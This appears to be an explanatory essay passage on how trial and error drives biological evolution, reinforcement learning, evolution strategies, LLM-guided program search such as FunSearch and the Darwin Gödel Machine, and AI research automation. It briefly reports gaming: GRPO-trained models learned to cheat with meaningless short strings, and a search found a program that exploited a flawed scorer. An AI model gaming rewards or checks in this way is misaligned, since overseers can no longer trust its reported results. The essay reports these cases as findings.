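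Potter's simulation helps explain the difference. It has 100 creatures with 200 genes each, and every gene is either good or bad. Each creature has two children, mutation flips each gene with 0.2% probability, and the best 100 children survive. Without sex, two families that acquire different good mutations can only compete, and one of the mutations usually disappears with the losing family. Sex lets a single child inherit both, so selection can act on many genes at once. *A finite-population bound on the selection limit* (Stillwell, 2026) formally links this to gradient descent. Under simple assumptions, selection changes the frequencies of all the varying genes together, by half a step along a type of gradient of average fitness.

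All these limits are per generation, and each generation contains many trials. Potter's creatures produce 200 children per generation, so even gaining ten genes per generation would average only one gene for every 20 trials.

Living populations also have two handicaps that a computer can largely avoid. First, luck affects which organisms reproduce. In a population of 10,000, it outweighs any advantage much smaller than one in 10,000, so selection can't act on that advantage effectively. A programmer can repeat a test until the difference between two candidates is clear. Second, copying DNA introduces errors, roughly one letter in a hundred million per generation in mammals, and most selection goes into removing the resulting damage. Computers copy files essentially without error, so an artificial search can devote nearly all its trials to improvement.

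### Why an optimal method can still be slow

Kimura assumed in his calculation that one type is always best. McGee and colleagues found that the calculation did not fit their experiments on *E. coli* with different mutations in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. In a varied or changing environment, any fixed mixture of types will sometimes do badly, and Kimura's measure counts that unavoidable loss as a cost of selection.

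The researchers therefore used regret instead. They compared the evolving lineage with one whose mixture of types stays fixed through the same sequence of environments. Regret is the growth that the evolving lineage loses relative to the fixed one because selection takes time to adjust. Information gain can't exceed regret, even if the environment changes arbitrarily or a type's fitness depends on how common it is. The bacteria stayed within this bound. In simple cases, the bound agrees with Kimura's original insight.

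The researchers also prove that selection is "asymptotically optimal" for the problem that populations face. Suppose, for example, that a lineage begins with *N* types in equal numbers, and offspring have the same type as their parents. Whatever the environment, the lineage includes all the descendants of its most successful type, so its final size is at least 1/*N* of what it would have been if all its members had started as that type. In Haldane's units, the total loss is at most ln *N* however long the process lasts, so the average loss per generation shrinks towards zero. No rival method can consistently do better in every environment.

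Selection is still slower than design, because this result covers only types that already exist. A population containing every possible 100-bit string would have a regret of at most 100 bits, but it would need more than 10<sup>30</sup> members, comparable to the number of bacteria on Earth. A real population has to wait for mutation to produce the right types, and in the puzzle most of the 1,100 trials tested copies that were no improvement. The guarantee also has to hold in environments with no pattern. A designer who knows the pattern in a particular problem, like the searcher who knew that the bits were independent, can do much better on it.

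The word "asymptotically" also matters, because it describes what happens after enough generations without specifying how long each one takes. McGee and colleagues quote the biologist Joseph Felsenstein's joke that selection "is less efficient than divine intervention" and therefore has a cost.

A small population wastes some of the evidence even when sorting existing types. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2022) compared a standard model of selection and chance with a Bayesian program, which keeps a probability for each hypothesis and updates it with every observation. Both had to identify the superior genotype. The Bayesian program was faster, although its uncertainty fluctuated more along the way.

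### Learning from rewards and learning from text

Turing applied the same reasoning to machines in 1950. He wrote that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would in his words end up "very sore indeed". Turing concluded that a teacher also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving instructions.

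Language models learn through both kinds of channel, and Thinking Machines estimated how much they learn through each. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model writes a long answer, called an episode, and receives one score at the end. The direction in which training changes the parameters depends only on what the model wrote. The reward enters through a single number, how much better than average the answer was. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, an episode can therefore teach the model at most roughly one bit about the task.

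A single trial often provides less than one bit of information. A model that succeeds half the time gets a full bit from each attempt, but the average falls to 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1% and to 0.00002 bits at one in a million. A model that never succeeds learns nothing, like the guesser in the puzzle's first version.

Predicting the next word provides much richer feedback than reinforcement learning, because every word in the text is a correct answer to compare with the model's prediction. Language models typically have a loss of about one bit per token (a word or part of one), so text supplies up to about one bit per token, while reinforcement learning supplies one bit per episode of thousands of tokens. The figure for text is an upper limit because it measures what a model would need to memorise the text perfectly, and a model that learns general rules absorbs less.

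The Chinese company DeepSeek used 5.3 million episodes to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model. If each episode provides at most one bit of information, the model received at most 5.3 million bits, about as much as forty novels contain. Developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens.

Thinking Machines tested part of this argument with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If reinforcement learning supplies very little information, a tiny add-on should have room for all of it. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Training an add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole model. Small add-ons ran out of capacity and fell behind when they were trained on large collections of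 text. The limit of one bit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning. For example, a program that also learned to predict its observations could get much more information from each episode.

These numbers make it puzzling that reinforcement learning works so well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that the method can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within hundreds or thousands of training steps, and that ten steps sometimes produce a clear gain. The essay's explanation, which it describes as speculative, is that the few bits reinforcement learning provides are all relevant to the task, while text provides far more information but most of it is irrelevant to any particular task. Evidence for this view is that training a model to predict its own successful answers word by word usually improves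 it less than reinforcement learning does, even though it provides far more bits per answer.

A few well-chosen bits are enough only if the learner already knows most of what it needs. In the puzzle, someone who had narrowed the 10<sup>30</sup> strings down to a thousand would have just ten bits left to learn. Training on text similarly narrows the possibilities for a language model, which knows English and a great deal of mathematics before it receives its first reward. Older programs that learned by reward alone had no such start, and needed enormous amounts of play to master simple Atari games that a person picks up in minutes. Rewards still provide few bits, but that matters much less now because they only have to adjust what a model has learned from text.

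### Random changes to billions of parameters

Evolution strategies train a model by randomly altering copies of it and learning only from the copies' scores. This seemed a poor way to train a language model, because a search over billions of parameters has billions of directions to explore. One theoretical analysis had found that the difficulty of such a search grows with the square of the number of parameters. Earlier projects had needed 10,000 or more altered copies at each step, even though their models had at most a few million parameters.

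Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used 30 copies at each step on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested the method on Countdown, a task where a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, the two most common reinforcement learning methods for language models. Each method scored the same total number of answers. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the models solved, using the better of two settings for GRPO.

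| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. They usually matched the final results of reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many scored answers. The researchers tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout, which makes the result more impressive. However, the comparison covers only one narrow task and fairly small models.

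One explanation is that training on text has changed how a model's performance responds to small changes in its parameters. *Neural Thickets* measured how often a small random change to a trained model's parameters improves its performance on a task. Helpful changes were very rare around small models but became steadily more common as the models grew. Most helpful changes improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others.

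Gan and Isola ran a miniature version of the experiment, which suggested that the variety of the training data matters. They trained small networks to continue simple curves and then altered them at random. An untrained network had no good variants nearby, while a network trained on many kinds of curve had plenty. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted lines almost perfectly, so random changes could not improve it. In language models, some of the improvement came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning, which was also true of some standard methods.

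Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that evolution strategies can work without finding good variants. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and compared each generation of altered copies with the parent model. At the start, many copies beat the parent, so the method might have worked simply by finding them. Partway through, almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing happened on Countdown, with a second language model, and in an image network with only 60,000 parameters.

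The method can make progress because it doesn't promote any of the copies. It moves the parent by

Δ*θ* = (*α*/*N*) Σ *Z<sub>i</sub>ε<sub>i</sub>*,

where *θ* is the parent's parameters, *N* the number of copies, *ε<sub>i</sub>* the random change made to copy *i*, and *α* the step size. *Z<sub>i</sub>* measures how far that copy's score was above or below the average of all the copies. Suppose the parent solves 60% of the puzzles and the copies solve between 50% and 54%. A copy at 54% pulls the parent in its direction, and a copy at 50% pushes it the opposite way, although both are worse than the parent.

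With so many parameters, all the random changes have almost the same length. Moving a well-tuned model that far in nearly any direction makes it worse, so every copy loses a similar amount of performance. The remaining differences between copies depend partly on how far each change happened to point in a useful direction. Adding up the weighted changes preserves the useful part, while the irrelevant parts mostly cancel. Dailey and colleagues checked this by applying only the best copy's change in each generation, scaled down to the size of a normal step. The model still improved, but less than when it used all 30 copies, so even the bad copies had provided information.

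Smaller random changes produced more copies that beat the parent, but slowed training. The score is slightly erratic from one point to the next, and when the changes are tiny, this noise hides the difference between good and bad directions. Very large changes also fail, because a copy's score is then a poor guide to which small step to take. The best size lies between these extremes, and is often large enough that every copy is worse than its parent. The number of copies that beat the parent is therefore a misleading measure of how much the search is learning.

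The cancellation is far from complete. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, Dailey and colleagues calculate that the irrelevant movement is √(7 × 10<sup>9</sup>/30), or about 15,000, times as large as the useful movement. Trained language models tolerate this well. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) measured how far the parameters drift during such training and found that the distance matched a random walk to within a few per cent. The drift may still be harmful, since Abdi and colleagues reported the same year that evolution strategies can make language models forget earlier abilities.

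In a separate test, evolution strategies gave more predictable results than GRPO, even though they change the model at random. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers and repeated each experiment four times. The final scores varied about five to fifteen times as much with GRPO as with evolution strategies. Each step of evolution strategies uses billions of random numbers, whose effects largely average out. Models trained with GRPO also sometimes learned to cheat by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, which never happened with evolution strategies in these tests.

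All of these successes began with a trained model. Evolution strategies can also train a language model from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* did this with a model that computes using only whole numbers, which makes gradient descent awkward to apply, but the experiment needed very large populations. The 30 copies that are enough to tune a trained model depend on what it has already learned from text, nearly always by gradient descent.

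## What happens when language models propose the variations

Evolution strategies make random changes to a language model, but researchers can also use an unchanged model to revise something else, usually a computer program. The model rewrites the program, an automatic test scores the new version, and a database stores the best versions. The model's next prompt includes some of these versions. This is still selection, but the variation is guided, because a model trained on a great deal of code is more likely to produce a change that works than random mutation is.

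In *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026) describe each call to the model as a draw from a "proposal distribution", meaning that some new programs are likely and others very unlikely. Older evolutionary software has one too, but its designer usually fixes it by hand, for example by setting how often each bit flips. With a language model, changing the prompt changes the distribution, so showing the model two good programs makes similar programs more likely.

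### One cycle of FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early success for this method. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The problem concerns strings of *n* digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three strings form a line if, at every position, their digits are all the same or all different. The goal is to find the largest collection of strings that contains no line. For *n* = 2 there are nine strings, and the largest such collection has four, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to *n* = 6.

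The researchers wrote a simple program that builds a collection one string at a time, always adding the string with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. They left this part fixed and let FunSearch change only the function that assigns the priorities. At the start, that function gave every string the same priority. One cycle then went as follows:

1. FunSearch keeps its programs in separate populations called islands. It picks an island and takes two programs from it, favouring short ones with high scores.
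2. It puts both in a prompt, labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and adds the opening line of version 2.
3. A language model called Codey writes the rest of version 2.
4. An evaluator runs the new function inside the fixed program and counts the strings in the resulting collection. This count is the score.
5. If the function crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise it stores the function, which can then appear in later prompts.

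The model's parameters never change, so all the search's progress is stored in the database. In a typical experiment, 15 samplers wrote programs while 150 processors tested them. The published results took about a million samples. For *n* = 8, FunSearch found a function that produces 512 strings, more than anyone had found before, so the model can't simply have reproduced a known answer.

The researchers could also read the winning programs. In a related problem, they noticed that a program produced by selection treated certain groups of positions symmetrically, and they understood this symmetry well enough to use it in designing solutions that had been out of reach.

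### From short functions to whole agents

In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the method from short functions to whole programs in many languages. A user describes the problem and provides a simple starting program and a way to score the results. Smith (2026) reports in *The Little Scientist* that AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solutions to about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set new records on about 20%. One record was for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, where it improved on a method from 1969. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *TurboEvolve* that such searches may need thousands of evaluations to make meaningful gains on hard tasks.

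*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to try to speed up calculations on encrypted data. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and Smith reports that another open-source system, ShinkaEvolve, has set records on several tasks with as few as 150 samples. This suggests that the method needs far fewer trials than it did in 2023, but better models, better search procedures and easier tasks could all have contributed.

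The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same method to an AI agent's own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with two simple tools. In each cycle, an agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The modified agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system chooses agents to modify in later cycles.

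After 80 cycles, each producing one new agent, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agent stayed the same. The gains came from changes around it, such as better editing tools and a way for the agent to review its own work.

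Each of the eighty trials involved far more work than one of FunSearch's million, because an agent had to rewrite its own software and then work through programming tasks. The researchers saved money by giving every new agent ten tasks first and testing only the more promising agents further.

The machine could not change its own rules for choosing parents and storing agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. In Hyperagents, another later system, the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

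### What selection adds to the model's knowledge

Selection and knowledge reduce the number of trials in different ways. Suppose a program needs six particular changes, each of which raises the score. The table shows roughly how many trials a search needs, on average, depending on how likely it is to propose the right change and whether it can keep partial successes.

| | Each change has a 1 in 10,000 chance | Each change has a 1 in 10 chance |
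|---|---|---|
| All six must appear in one attempt | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 million |
| The search finds one at a time and keeps it | 60,000 | 60 |

Moving from the left column to the right adds knowledge to the search, and moving from the top row to the bottom adds selection. If the model's knowledge lets it get all six changes right in half of its attempts, selecting among partial successes adds almost nothing.

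Smith's results look like this last case. Smith, an independent researcher, set out to replace evolution with the scientific method. An AI agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, test it and explain any difference between prediction and result. When it got stuck, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The agent wrote an algorithm that scored 0.842 on average, compared with 0.803 for a standard tool, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The algorithm also ran 11 times faster than the tool.

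Smith then registered a plan for testing which parts of the procedure had helped. The experiment ran ten versions of the loop ten times each and compared them with independent single attempts by the same model. A run lasted 15 rounds, so the fair comparison was with the best of 15 single attempts, which scored about 0.846 on the test used during the search. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat this. The full scientific procedure averaged only 0.803 and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The most successful version, whose prompt contained only the problem, the scoring interface, a starting program and the last attempt, reached 0.891.

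Even that advantage disappeared on a separate benchmark that the agents had not used. The simple loop's best program scored 0.874 there, and the best single attempt scored 0.876. Smith concluded that the agents had been sampling and recombining what the model already knew. But the experiment covered only one model and one task, and researchers had been publishing algorithms for that task for thirty years. A model that has learned from that work may be able to write a good algorithm in one attempt. Selection should matter more when the solution is several steps beyond anything the model is likely to write at once.

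### Why 2,100 calls and 2,000,000 programs are not comparable

Smith's paper also contrasts its 2,100 calls to a model with the 2,000,000 programs that FunSearch needed for one mathematical construction. This roughly thousandfold difference is not a reliable measure of how much hypotheses improve a search's efficiency, because the tasks and models were different. Smith used GLM-4.7 in 2026 to look for a better DNA tool, while FunSearch used a much older model in 2023 to look for a record in pure mathematics.

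Smith's calls and FunSearch's samples are also different units. Each of Smith's calls started an agent that could read files, search the web and revise its code, using about 106,000 tokens on average. A FunSearch sample was one short function. The searches differ far less in cost than in these counts, at a few hundred dollars for Smith's and $800 to $1,400 for FunSearch's. The hypotheses can't explain the smaller number of calls, because Smith's own experiment found that they didn't improve the score.

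Smith points out that evolutionary search is easy to run in parallel, whereas in hypothesis testing each new hypothesis depends on the result of the last test. Suppose every trial takes a minute. A sequence of 2,100 trials takes about a day and a half, however many machines are available. An evolutionary search of two million independent trials takes nine days on 150 machines, but only a little over two hours on 15,000. With enough machines, the evolutionary search could therefore finish first, though it would cost much more. Real evolutionary searches can't be completely parallel, because a program needs a score before the system can choose it as a parent.

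### Letting the model run its own experiments

Hypotheses may be more useful when the model can investigate them. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an evolutionary search that differed in only one respect. In one, the model could write and run up to ten small experiments before submitting each program for scoring. In the other, it had to rely on the scores of earlier programs.

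One task was to pack items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. In one run, the model generated 400 practice sequences and looked at where the usual rule wasted space. 58% of the waste was in bins with too little room left for even the smallest item. The model then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste and wrote a new packing rule based on the estimate. With this rule, its first submission, the number of bins exceeded a theoretical minimum by 5.4%, down from 6.6%.

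Across two tasks and three language models, the version with experiments always had the best average result. In five of the six combinations, it needed at most 20 scored programs to match what OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, achieved in 180 rounds. That count excludes the experiments, which made each run several times as expensive as one without them. Even so, the version with experiments matched OpenEvolve's quality at lower cost with two of the models and at about the same cost with the third.

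Peng and colleagues' findings don't necessarily conflict with Smith's, because Smith's procedure made agents write more about results they already had, while Peng and colleagues let the model collect new evidence. One of Smith's comparisons also suggests that information matters more than procedure. In a loop without the scientific steps, replacing the detailed results for each protein with a single score lowered the average best result from 0.861 to 0.823.

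Peng and colleagues also provide a rare comparison of guided and traditional evolutionary search. They gave five systems data generated by twelve known equations and checked whether each system recovered the equations' forms, ignoring negligible extra terms. PySR, which evolves formulas without a language model, recovered one. LLM-SR, in which a model proposes formulas, recovered three. The AgenticEvolve search recovered six without experiments and eleven with them. Each system ran only once per problem, and PySR's budget was not comparable with the others', so we can't tell from these results how many trials guidance saves. But they suggest that a model's knowledge helps, and that letting it run experiments can help even more.

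### What makes a model good at proposing changes

A model that answers questions well is not always the best at improving programs. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models in the same evolutionary search on eight tasks, including planning routes, packing bins and finding equations. They ran each model twice on each task, with 30 generations of ten proposals per run, for a total of 72,000 proposals.

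Models that did well without any search usually finished well too, but some with nearly identical starting ability finished with very different scores. How often a run improved on its best score so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as starting ability did. How different the proposals were from earlier ones explained almost none of it. Successful models tended to make small, reliable improvements in a promising area, while weaker ones jumped between very different ideas.

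The result is partly true by definition, because a run that keeps beating its own record will tend to finish with a high score. The researchers therefore also replaced some of a good refiner's proposals with those of a poor refiner that had similar starting ability. Replacing a larger share made the results worse on route planning and bin packing, though the effect on a third task was weaker. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, were old by 2026, so their ranking matters less than the finding that refinement is a partly separate skill.

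### How informed proposals narrow a search

The knowledge that makes a model's proposals useful can also make them repetitive. Unlike random mutation, a model is biased towards the kinds of program that were common in its training, and it tends to stay close to the program in its prompt.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this tendency by removing selection. They asked a model to change a small program that controls an agent on a grid, then to keep changing the result for 300 steps, and they accepted every valid program. They ran 150 of these chains, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. To separate new structures from minor edits, they reduced each program to a skeleton that ignores details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

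The typical chain visited only about ten skeletons in 300 steps, and 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20. Random mutation from the same starting programs visited about 143. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140 skeletons on average, about as many as random mutation, while asking for "a small mutation" produced fewer than two. The choice of model also mattered: Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept a single skeleton for the whole chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 225. The study used a tiny programming language, so models may repeat themselves less in ordinary code. It didn't measure whether the programs were any good, so much of the variety from random mutation may be useless. Selection might also push a search out of these loops, but the experiment wasn't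 designed to test that.

### Archives of diverse solutions

Most systems try to prevent this narrowing by storing more than the current best program. FunSearch's islands evolve separately, so variants of one early success can't fill the whole database. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best program in each cell. A short program that scores 60 can be kept alongside a long one that scores 80 because they occupy different cells. Changes to the short program may eventually produce one better than both, so an archive can help a search that has stopped improving.

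The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and keeps every agent that can still edit code. It favours parents that score well and have few offspring, but even a poor agent has some chance of selection. The system did worse when Zhang, Hu and colleagues made it always build on its latest version, and also when they had the original agent make all the modifications. Both keeping old agents and improving the agents that make the modifications therefore contributed to its performance.

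An archive may still contain many versions of one idea, because programs with different code can work in the same way. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the model describe each program's strategy in words and groups the archive by those descriptions. When the model writes a new program, it receives one strategy from the parent's group and one from another group. Every ten generations, it also reviews which strategies have stopped improving. The method raised scores by an average of 20.6% on four tasks in computer systems.

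If a system calls a model several times with similar prompts, the answers may be near-duplicates, because no call has access to the others' answers. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues ask for several distinct programs in one call, and request more of them when the search stalls.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that novelty helped when a search was already concentrated in a promising area. These methods may therefore be compatible with the finding that novelty doesn't predict success, because an archive can preserve several such areas while the model makes small improvements within each.

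### Luck and unfair comparisons

Researchers often compare these systems by running each one once, which can give the wrong winner. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three search strategies on five tasks. They ran each strategy 40 times per task, with 200 proposals per run, and calculated the expected best score for every smaller combination of runs and proposals.

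On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud computers, the strategy called EvoX came last when each strategy had one run and first when each had forty. On a scheduling task with about 800 proposals to divide among runs, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. Nobody yet knows how to predict the best split without trying the alternatives.

Smith's experiments show how much luck can matter. An evolutionary system produced the program with the highest score on the separate benchmark, 0.882, but two more runs of the same set-up produced programs that scored 0.805 and 0.702. A single high score is therefore weak evidence of what the next run will achieve, and weak evidence that evolution was responsible. Oved and colleagues mainly compared evolutionary strategies with one another and included repeated sampling without evolution only as a reference, so their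 study casts more doubt on published rankings than on evolutionary search itself.

### The need for a cheap and reliable score

All these systems depend on an automatic score, and a search can exploit mistakes in it. One of Oved and colleagues' tasks was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The scoring program checked for duplicates but not for missing transactions. A strategy called AdaEvolve found a program that scheduled only one transaction in two of its 40 runs. Its score was more than four times that of any other strategy. A researcher who ran AdaEvolve once would have had a 95% chance of missing the flaw. Luo and colleagues' average gain of 20.6% includes a transaction-scheduling task from the same benchmark collection, so it may partly reflect the same flaw.

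A score can also mislead without containing an obvious mistake. In one of Smith's runs, the score used for selection kept rising while performance on the separate benchmark improved from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699. Choosing the highest scorer from a large pool of single attempts could cause the same problem, even without a long search. The more candidates a system tries, the more likely it is to find one that does well only on the test used for selection.

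Scoring also has to be quick. With 150 processors, a million tests that take a minute each finish in less than five days. If each test took a day, the same million would take 18 years. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore restricted FunSearch to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to evaluate. Guided variation reduces the number of tests needed, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 cycles show, but AI systems that choose research experiments may still have to wait a long time for each result.

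Writing a good score can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research and spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what to specify only after seeing early results. Faster proposals and tests therefore don't remove the time people spend on their own trial and error over the goal.

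## How fast AI research can run its own trials

AI researchers also search by trial and error. One of them proposes an idea, such as a new way of filtering the training text, trains a model with it and another without it, and keeps the idea if the first model scores better. Each trial therefore costs at least one training run, and the speed of the whole search is

progress per month = trials per month × average gain per trial.

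Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, which provide about 720,000 chip-hours a month, and each trial takes 7,200 chip-hours. It can then run 100 trials a month. If one idea in ten works, and each success makes training 2% more efficient, the average gain is 0.2% per trial, and ten successes compound to a gain of 22% in a month. If the researchers choose better ideas, so that one in five works, the average gain doubles to 0.4%, and twenty successes compound to 49%. With the same 100 trials a month, the company then progresses as fast as it would have with 2,000 chips and the old success rate.

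Progress also becomes slightly easier to forecast. When ten successes are expected in a month, the actual total typically differs by about three, or 30%, by chance. When twenty are expected, it differs by about four, or 20%.

Hiring faster programmers would make no difference in this example, because the chips are already in use all month. The company would benefit only from better research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

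### Measuring the choice of experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this skill in 20 language models. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran each experiment on a single H100, a common AI chip. A run ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

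Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford also attempted the tasks, with the same programmer and budgets. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. If that attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

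Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because multipliers often differed enormously between tasks. Each Opus run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including salary.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of their final results has not started to rise faster. Growth in the multiplier matters more to a company that wants to repeat known kinds of improvement cheaply, while growth in final scores is more relevant to whether AI research will soon produce results that people could not.

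Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known parts, a few modified a part, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either, so tasks this short may not give anyone much reason to invent.

The best experts did have one clear advantage. They first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same training, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. A researcher who doesn't measure this variation will sometimes keep a change that did nothing and build on it.

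The tasks also had fast, reliable scores, which many research problems lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts Opus 5.0 was compared with had been able to see their scores.

Choosing a problem is a different skill from choosing the next experiment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people. But the researchers may have been wrong about which proposals would succeed, whereas *TasteVal* scored actual outcomes.

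### How much of a trial agents can do

Somebody also has to write the code for each experiment, watch the training run and analyse the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how much of this work the company's agents do. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without human intervention, 23% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed what they delegated over that period, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

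Success rates on different tasks vary widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

A higher success rate matters more when a trial involves several tasks. If a trial needs three tasks in a row and agents succeed at each independently 23% of the time, they finish about one trial in 80 without human help. Doubling the success rate to 46% raises that to about one in ten, an eightfold increase. But if one of the three tasks is the kind of coding at which agents usually fail, people will still have to help with most trials.

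Each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI. Running time doesn't measure the quality of the work, and researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgment. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

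METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a small randomised experiment on the same question, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up a person's work is still a long way from replacing them, and in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early tests by Epoch AI.

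### Whether computing power sets the limit

Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies to AI research if its experiments need large computers and a lot of time. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument about bottlenecks in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

The same arithmetic shows why people disagree about AI research. If thinking and programming take nine days of a ten-day trial and training takes one, agents that did the thinking and programming instantly would make trials ten times faster. If training takes nine of the ten days, the same agents would make trials only 11% faster. Further improvements in agents also bring smaller speedups, because training takes up a growing share of the remaining time.

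Even people who expect very fast progress take this limit seriously, but they expect progress to continue because they think AI systems will get more out of each experiment. *AI 2027*, quoted in a post about measuring research taste called *TastyBench*, warns that without better choice of experiments, research would meet "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

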